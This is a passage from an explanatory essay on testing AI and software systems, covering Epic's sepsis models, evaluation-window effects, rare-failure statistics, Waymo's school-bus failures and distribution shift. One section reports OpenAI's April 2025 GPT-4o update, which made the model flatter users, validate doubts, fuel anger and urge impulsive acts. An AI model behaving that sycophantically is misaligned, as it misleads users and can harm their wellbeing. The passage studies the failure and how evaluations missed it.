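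Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores from patients whose alerts came only after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but did not use the clinically meaningful definition.

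Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases. It also would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, since the AUC covers every possible threshold.

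A second Michigan study, published in 2024, measured how much the score depends on timing. It covered 77,000 adults, of whom nearly 5% had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives three results for the same model:

| Predictions counted | Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 87% |
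| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood, when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think the model detects this suspicion from the tests and treatments in the record. Before doctors act, its ranking is barely better than chance. This dependence also makes the 87% a poor guide to how the model would perform under changed conditions. If a staff shortage delayed blood cultures by several hours, the model's scores might also rise several hours later, with little effect on an AUC that counts the whole stay.

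*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model alerted at some point in 41% of the visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

The model's AUC also varies between hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis prevalence alone cannot explain this, since a change in prevalence does not by itself affect the AUC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients.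 A hospital that opens a cancer ward might therefore see both the model's AUC and its precision change, for different reasons.

### A better model, with mostly false alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It clearly outperformed the first version on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would give 60% sensitivity.

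| Health system | AUC | Sepsis prevalence | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alerts is false than in Oregon because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of its alerts would be correct. The alert thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer, but its AUC would still have been 0.82.

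The AUC also leaves out patients who had no usable score. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore scores from the first hour of care if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases amounts to detecting about 42% of all cases. If the laboratory became slower, the excluded group could grow while the published sensitivity stayed at 60%.

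*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled the independent evidence on Epic's tools from 22 studies, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for predicting readmission, 0.76 for end-of-life care and 0.79 for general deterioration. A model for predicting missed appointments had an AUC of 0.62. All the averages were lower than Epic's own figures, and those for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care fell below Epic's published confidence intervals.

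Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. The objection is fair for sepsis, given the results from the four health systems. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic figures quoted in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, so the lower average still applies to a tool in use. The reviewers also found large differences between studies, so a hospital cannot tell from an average of 0.65 how well the model would work for its own patients.

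### How the evaluation window changes the score

A sepsis model makes dozens of predictions for each patient, and researchers must decide which ones to count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compared three common methods, using a neural network trained on US intensive-care patients and applied, unchanged, to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin.

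The fixed-horizon method counts one prediction per patient, made a set time before sepsis began, such as six hours. The peak-score method uses the highest score at any time before sepsis. The continuous method counts every hourly score, which should be high in the six hours before sepsis and low at all other times.

On the Berlin patients, the continuous method gave an AUC of 0.67 and the fixed-horizon method 0.61. On the US test data, the continuous method gave 0.84 and the fixed-horizon method slightly more, so no simple correction converts one method's figure into the other's. A one-hour window raised the AUC on the US data to 0.87 for the continuous method and 0.92 for the fixed-horizon method. A warning one hour ahead is easier to give than one six hours ahead, but it leaves less time for treatment.

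Researchers must also choose a reference time for patients who never develop sepsis, since these patients have no onset to count back from. Some researchers count back from discharge, which makes the task easier because patients about to leave are usually stable. Others give each of these patients the onset time of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis. On the US data, this matching reduced the fixed-horizon AUC by 0.14 and raised the peak-score AUC by 0.04.

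A patient's peak score depends partly on length of stay, because a longer stay gives more chances for a high score. If a hospital began discharging patients without sepsis earlier, their peak scores would tend to fall, and the AUC could rise with no improvement in the model.

The Berlin study also counted false alarms. With the alarm threshold set to give 80% sensitivity in each place, patients without sepsis triggered 0.25 alarms an hour in the US data and 0.55 in Berlin, more than twice as many.

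In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. When they evaluated the model once per hospitalisation, its AUC was 0.86 and it gave six false alerts for every correct one. When they evaluated its predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and the number of false alerts per correct one was 24.

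They argue that the usual peak-score method is biased. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it doesn't count earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, which usually lasted only a few hours. In intensive care, patients without sepsis tend to stay longer than patients with sepsis take to develop it, which may be why the method had the opposite bias in the Berlin study.

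The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see, because the Boston hospitals used the untuned version of the model and the researchers averaged a separate AUC for each hour. In the four-system study, the AUC for single predictions was still 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for too many alerts, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful.

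### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good scores can also lead a developer to release a worse language model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

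OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals have different weights, so together they work like a composite index. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

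Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more trust in the favourable results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

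The user trial was weak evidence against this failure. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, a model that learns to please them will score well in both training and the trial. More users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

OpenAI is the only source for these events, and its account contains no scores from the tests or the trial, so outsiders cannot check whether a closer look at the same data would have revealed the problem. The account also raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it does not measure whether any harm occurred. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so any harm could have affected many people.

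### What summary metrics are good for, and what a few more would add

Summary metrics are still useful despite these cases. A hospital that compares models from different sites needs a measure that does not change merely because one site has more disease. The Berlin study used the AUC for this reason, since sepsis prevalence was 10.3% in Berlin and 5.6% in the US data. Anyone who compared Oregon with MetroHealth on precision alone would conclude that the model worked better in Oregon, but most of the difference in precision came from prevalence.

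Summary metrics are also more precise than subgroup metrics when data are limited. With 2,552 sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues (2021) could estimate sensitivity to within about two percentage points. Separate estimates for 20 small groups of those patients would have been far less precise, and the worst might have looked poor only by chance.

Agreeing on a single metric in advance also makes it harder for a supplier to report only its best results. But if the evaluation method isn't fixed too, the supplier can still choose one that favors its system. In the US data from the Berlin study, a supplier could have reported an AUC of 0.84 or 0.92 for the same network, depending on the method and window it chose.

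A small fixed set of metrics keeps most of these advantages. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the disease, recommends reporting sensitivity and precision at the thresholds clinicians use, in addition to the AUC. A hospital would also need to know whether predicted risks still match how often sepsis occurs (calibration), and how much warning the model gives before doctors act. For the first version of Epic's model at Michigan, such a report would have listed a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12% alongside the AUC. A buyer could have seen from those two figures that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and that most of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

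Each metric in the set needs its own minimum, because averaging them would recreate the composite index and let a good AUC make up for missed patients. However, separate minimums make it more likely that a sound system will fail by chance. If each of five independent checks has a 5% chance of failing a sound system, about 23% of sound systems will fail at least one. Setting the chance at 1% per check reduces this to about 5%, but makes real declines harder to detect.

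Prediction scores also cannot show whether patients benefit, so a hospital that rejects a model because of its scores might lose a useful tool. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a children's sepsis model performed worse in two emergency departments than its supplier had reported. But after the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of intravenous fluid almost 17 minutes sooner on average. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed, and the fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance.

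A fixed set of tests covers only the failures that someone thought to measure. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. This promise will be hard to apply because experienced testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI will have to decide which of those doubts justify a delay before it has measurements to support them.

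## Why ordinary testing says little about rare, severe failures

A separate minimum score for each kind of error is useful only if the test contains enough errors of that kind to count. The most harmful errors can be so rare that a test of ordinary size contains none.

Rare, severe failures matter because of what they add to the expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of error times its severity, summed over all kinds. This is the risk sum from the first section with the cases grouped by kind of error.

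Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to check a million prescriptions a year, and its safety committee gives each kind of error a severity score.

| Error | Chance per prescription | Severity score | Errors a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless query that delays a prescription | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed mild drug interaction | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
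| Missed fatal overdose | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

Missed overdoses are 10 of the 11,010 errors but account for 83% of the expected harm. Halving them would reduce expected harm by 42%, while removing all the other errors would reduce it by only 17%. Yet a test on 1,000 prescriptions would typically show about ten needless queries and one missed interaction, and 99 out of 100 such tests would show no missed overdoses.

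The result depends on the severity scores, which are judgements. If a missed overdose scored 1,000 instead of 10,000, missed overdoses would make up only a third of the expected harm. Prescriptions like these are still high-consequence cases, meaning that an error causes severe harm, however rarely they occur.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. It sets an upper bound on the rate, which a short calculation gives. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

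(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty test runs of *n* trials would finish without a failure.

If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that allows for up to 300 failures a day. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A test of AI agents on long tasks may have only 30 trials, and even if all of them succeed, the bound is about 10%.

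The rule requires trials that are independent and representative of real use. Ten thousand X-rays from 1,000 patients provide less evidence than one X-ray from each of 10,000 patients, because X-rays of the same patient resemble each other. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Suppose a system fails only under one condition, which occurs in 0.1% of cases, and that it fails in 20% of those cases. The condition may define a subgroup that nobody has labelled. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, or 200 failures a day if the system is used a million times daily. A test of 1,000 random cases has an 82% chance of showing no failures and a 37% chance of not including the condition at all.

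If the condition becomes ten times as common, the system will fail 2,000 times a day, although its failure rate under the condition is still 20%. A larger test would not have protected the system's owner from this change. If the system had passed 10,000 test cases without a failure, which would happen about 14% of the time, the resulting upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.03%. That bound was correct under the old conditions, when the true rate was 0.02%, but the new rate is 0.2%, nearly seven times the bound.

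### How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what can be learned about very reliable software by watching it run. Civil aviation usually required less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They did not think this unreasonable, because by an estimate they quote, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

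Their calculation is Bayesian: it starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that software which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

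Repairing faults during the test does not avoid this problem. In one command and control system, testers repaired faults as they appeared, and the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. That less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs take longer to reach and remove less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures afterwards. They add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

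*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most critical level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence.

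| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test without a single failure | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

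The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety from deaths and injuries by test-driving alone before release. Developers could feasibly drive the distance given for injuries in the first row, but only a test with no injuries at all would count, which Kalra and Paddock considered unrealistic.

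### What the faster methods assume

Several methods reduce the number of trials. Each replaces trials with an assumption, and a change in conditions can make that assumption false.

**Scenario tests** concentrate on the cases thought to be dangerous because, when failures are rare, standard testing can devote most of its effort to uneventful scenarios (DNV, 2026). In the example above, where the system fails 20% of the time under a rare condition, 14 tests under that condition have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Random testing would need about 15,000 cases for the same chance. Scenario tests can also help set a limit on the failure rate. If the condition occurs in 0.1% of cases, 3,000 tests under it without a failure limit its contribution to one failure per million uses. The tester has to know that the condition exists and how common it is, and the staged cases must resemble real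 ones. Failures outside the condition require separate evidence.

**Importance sampling** estimates the overall failure rate from a test that deliberately includes more dangerous cases than real use does. It weights each failure by how often its type of case occurs in real use, divided by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in 0.1% of real use but in half of 1,000 test cases. About 100 of those 500 cases fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the true rate. A random test would need over half a million cases to be as precise.

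If the condition later becomes ten times as common, an analyst who knows this can raise the weight to 0.02 and get the new rate of 0.2% without another test. If nobody notices the change, the estimate will be ten times too low. Misjudging which cases are dangerous can also badly distort the estimate. An ordinary case in this test has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure among the 500 ordinary cases would add 0.2 percentage points, ten times the original estimate.

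**Conservative Bayesian inference** gives credit for evidence other than tests, such as a careful design process. The assessor gives one statement instead of a complete prior belief, for example "I am 90% confident that this system fails no more than once in a million uses". The method then uses the most pessimistic prior belief consistent with that statement. In this example, after 10,000 trials without a failure, the assessor can be at least 96% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The rule of three would require 30,000 such trials for 95% confidence in the same bound.

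Fewer trials are needed here because the assessor started with 90% confidence. Starting at 50% would have given only 73% after the same trials. For the original claim of one in a million, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many trials pass without failure, because the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% of belief just above that rate, and trials can hardly distinguish the two. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could usually justify strong prior beliefs. If a development method has produced ten successful products in ten attempts, their formula still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail to meet its requirement, even if all eleven products are alike. The design evidence may also concern conditions that no longer hold.

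**Forecasting from small evaluations** is a newer approach for language models. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so a query that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 would usually look safe in a test with one response per query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) instead estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Small chances add up over many queries, so if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

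To forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries with at least this score) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Extending the line to a share of 1 in 90,000 gives the score, and hence the elicitation probability, to expect from the worst of 90,000 queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

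They tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using queries seeking information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The paper also reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the rest were wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A developer could therefore use such a forecast as a warning that a clean evaluation is misleading, but hardly as proof that a failure rate is below a limit.

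These forecasts predict what happens when a model receives more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts in that distribution. They hope past queries will often be representative, but note that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while going from a thousand test queries to the billions a deployed model may receive is a factor of more than a million.

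### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has a far larger record of real use than most AI developers. It reports that its cars drove over 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. By its calculation, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (841 fewer), and in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The research has been peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026), though analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

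The 82% reduction in injury crashes is well supported, since it implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. In its data to March 2026, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 82% and 99%, though even 82% would be a large improvement.

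Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for a test fleet, but Waymo drove most of its miles while already carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock also treat every mile as a trial of the same system, whereas Waymo has repeatedly replaced its software. A new release can contain a fault that earlier miles could not have exposed, as happened in the late summer of 2025.

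### The failures to stop for school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it, passing its extended stop arm and coming close to children getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. In its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

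Waymo explained the cause in a recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, after which it sometimes wrongly classed one of its cars waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, recorded the first known event on 22 September and identified the fault in October. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

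Crash statistics could not have revealed this failure, because they don't count a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. Crashes would also have accumulated too slowly. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which it covered about 18 million miles. At the fatality rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's report, 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance.

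School districts had better evidence, because cameras on their buses record passing cars. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. Some of Austin's violations came after the recall. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, before the release that Waymo blames, though the article doesn't date each violation.

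Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and expressed confidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers around school buses (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Checking that comparison would require the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars illegally pass and the same share for human drivers. The districts' counts supply only part of the Waymo figure. If "thousands" means 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks come to about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 1,000 realistic bus encounters would have a 42% chance of showing no violation. The real rate could be lower if there were more encounters, or higher if many violations went without a citation.

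The absence of collisions in 32 violations is weak evidence that collisions are rare. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a collision in up to one of every 11 violations. Waymo also argues from the design of its cars that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus. These sensors reduce the danger but don't remove it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

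Waymo's case is still strong if we consider only expected harm. Even at the upper limit, the 32 violations would have led to about three collisions, while the company says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. But the number of crashes avoided doesn't show that the cars stop for school buses, and the people exposed to this failure are mostly children who never chose to use the service.

### What happened after the fix

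On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison, although it is only one incident.

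In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo answered that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

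Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents occurred before the spring. The fix could still have helped even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only nine weeks and NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. If 60% of the incidents happened in the 36 school weeks after the fix and 40% in the nine weeks before it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders would need the dates and the total to calculate the actual change, and NHTSA's public filing does not give the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

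Waymo's run without citations covers about 20 school weeks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, compared with about 1.7 before the fix. That suggests the rate fell by at least 90%, provided that Waymo's cars met as many stopped buses as before and that cameras and police caught the same share of violations. It does not show which change was responsible, because the January incident involved a human error that the November software fix did not address.

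### Whether the list of worst cases ever ends

Hazard analysis limits the task of testing worst cases by starting from the harm instead of the scene. This addresses an objection developers sometimes raise, that nobody can test every worst case because someone can always imagine another. In System Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used method, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a car hitting a child. They then list the actions that control the system and consider whether each could be unsafe if the system omits it, performs it when it shouldn't, times it wrongly, or ends it too soon or too late. Ten actions examined in these four ways give 40 entries. A single entry, "The car stops for a school bus but moves off too soon," covers the Atlanta incident, the August software fault and the remote assistant's mistake.

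Analysts can rank the entries by expected harm and work down the list until the remaining expected harm is small compared with the risk they will accept. This ranking needs a probability for each entry, but ordinary tests cannot supply one for rare failures. Analysts therefore have to give extra weight to severity and distrust low probability estimates.

A finished list can still omit hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise failures that arise when components each meet their own requirements but interact in ways nobody anticipated. Waymo's fault arose similarly, from a new prediction method combined with an older feature for keeping out of the way of buses. An analysis written before August would have described that feature combined with the earlier prediction method. Analysts can also miss hazards by defining the system too narrowly. Those who considered only the car would have left out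 the assistant in Michigan. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied the method to a prescription monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used them.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing simpler "guards" around an AI component because they doubt that developers can foresee every fault inside it. A guard that kept a self-driving car still whenever a school bus's stop arm was out would work against any fault that could make the car move, including faults no analyst had listed. But the guard would have to recognise the stop arm, which usually requires machine learning as well.

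The other option is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026, because its cars might drive into standing water on higher-speed roads or continue at speed through closed freeway construction zones. While it worked on permanent fixes, it tightened its weather limits and restricted freeway driving. Such limits mean that cars encounter the dangerous conditions less often, so they help even when nobody knows how often the cars fail in those conditions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons while pupils use the buses, and was still asking in late January 2026. If Waymo's crash figures are right, that limit would also add some risk, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

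## Why performance on past data may not predict future performance

Every test of an AI system uses data from the past. How developers divide that data between training and testing determines which changes a test can reveal. Suppose a supplier has chest X-rays taken at five hospitals from 2021 to 2025. For a random split, it picks a fifth of the X-rays at random for testing and trains its tool on the rest. For a split by time, it trains the tool on X-rays from 2021 to 2024 and tests it on those from 2025. For a split by site, it trains the tool on X-rays from four hospitals and tests it on those from the fifth.

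### What each split can reveal

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of years, hospitals and machines. If one hospital bought a new machine in 2025, both sets contain films from it, so the tool has already learned from that machine before the test. The score estimates the tool's average error on films from 2021 to 2025. Even a very large test set cannot show how the tool performs on films made after its training ended, because both sets end on the same date.

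Testing a model on data from after its training period shows how much its performance drops over time, and the drop can be large. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.724 when the training data included the later years, but 0.357 when the model was trained on 2013 to 2016 and tested on 2017 to 2020. The drop was smaller in a similar comparison for rainfall, which used eleven months of weather data. Accuracy was 47.6% when the months were mixed and 46.1% when the later months were held out for testing.

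Splitting data by time at a single date tests a model on only one change of period. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, a random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on the following day. With a second starting date, the two AUCs differed by less than 0.001. A developer who tried only the second date would have concluded that the random split did not meaningfully overstate performance.

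Splitting data by site tests how a system would perform somewhere new. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports results for one system on both later claims and claims from 24 healthcare providers excluded from training. The system's score, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.777 on the later claims and 0.677 on the excluded providers' claims. Providers in the training data accounted for 95.4% of the later claims, so that test barely measured performance on unfamiliar providers. Precision depends on how common denials are, so different denial rates may explain part of the gap.

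The choice of split can also affect which model a developer buys or builds. *TabReD* (2024) compared models for data in tables and found that they ranked differently on random and time-based splits. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, lost some of its lead when the test data came from a later period.

### How far the risk can rise

A simple bound limits how much worse a system can become when the distribution changes from P to Q. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over every pair of film and correct answer:

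TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*x*, *y*) − Q(*x*, *y*)|.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pair in common. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q).

The change in risk is Σ (Q(*x*, *y*) − P(*x*, *y*)) · L(f(*x*), *y*). Pairs that have become rarer cannot increase this sum. Pairs that have become more common add at most the probability they gained, since no loss exceeds 1. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the change, so the total gained equals the total lost. Each is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which is therefore the most the risk can increase.

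The mobile machine in the first section produced a tenth of the films, so the distance is 0.1 and the tested risk of 0.3% could rise to at most 10.3%. The earlier calculation gave a lower maximum, 3.27%, because it also accounted for only three in ten mobile films showing disease.

The bound is much weaker when losses reflect severity. If the worst loss is M instead of 1, the risk can rise by M times the distance. The prescription checker had an expected harm of 0.12 per prescription, and a missed fatal overdose scored 10,000. With a distance of one in 10,000, the expected harm could rise to 1.12, more than nine times the old figure.

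Before a change, nobody has a sample from Q, so the hospital cannot measure the distance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, point out that without strong assumptions about how the data evolves, future data can be arbitrarily different. A supplier that measures the distance between past years and assumes next year's will be no greater is still forecasting from past data.

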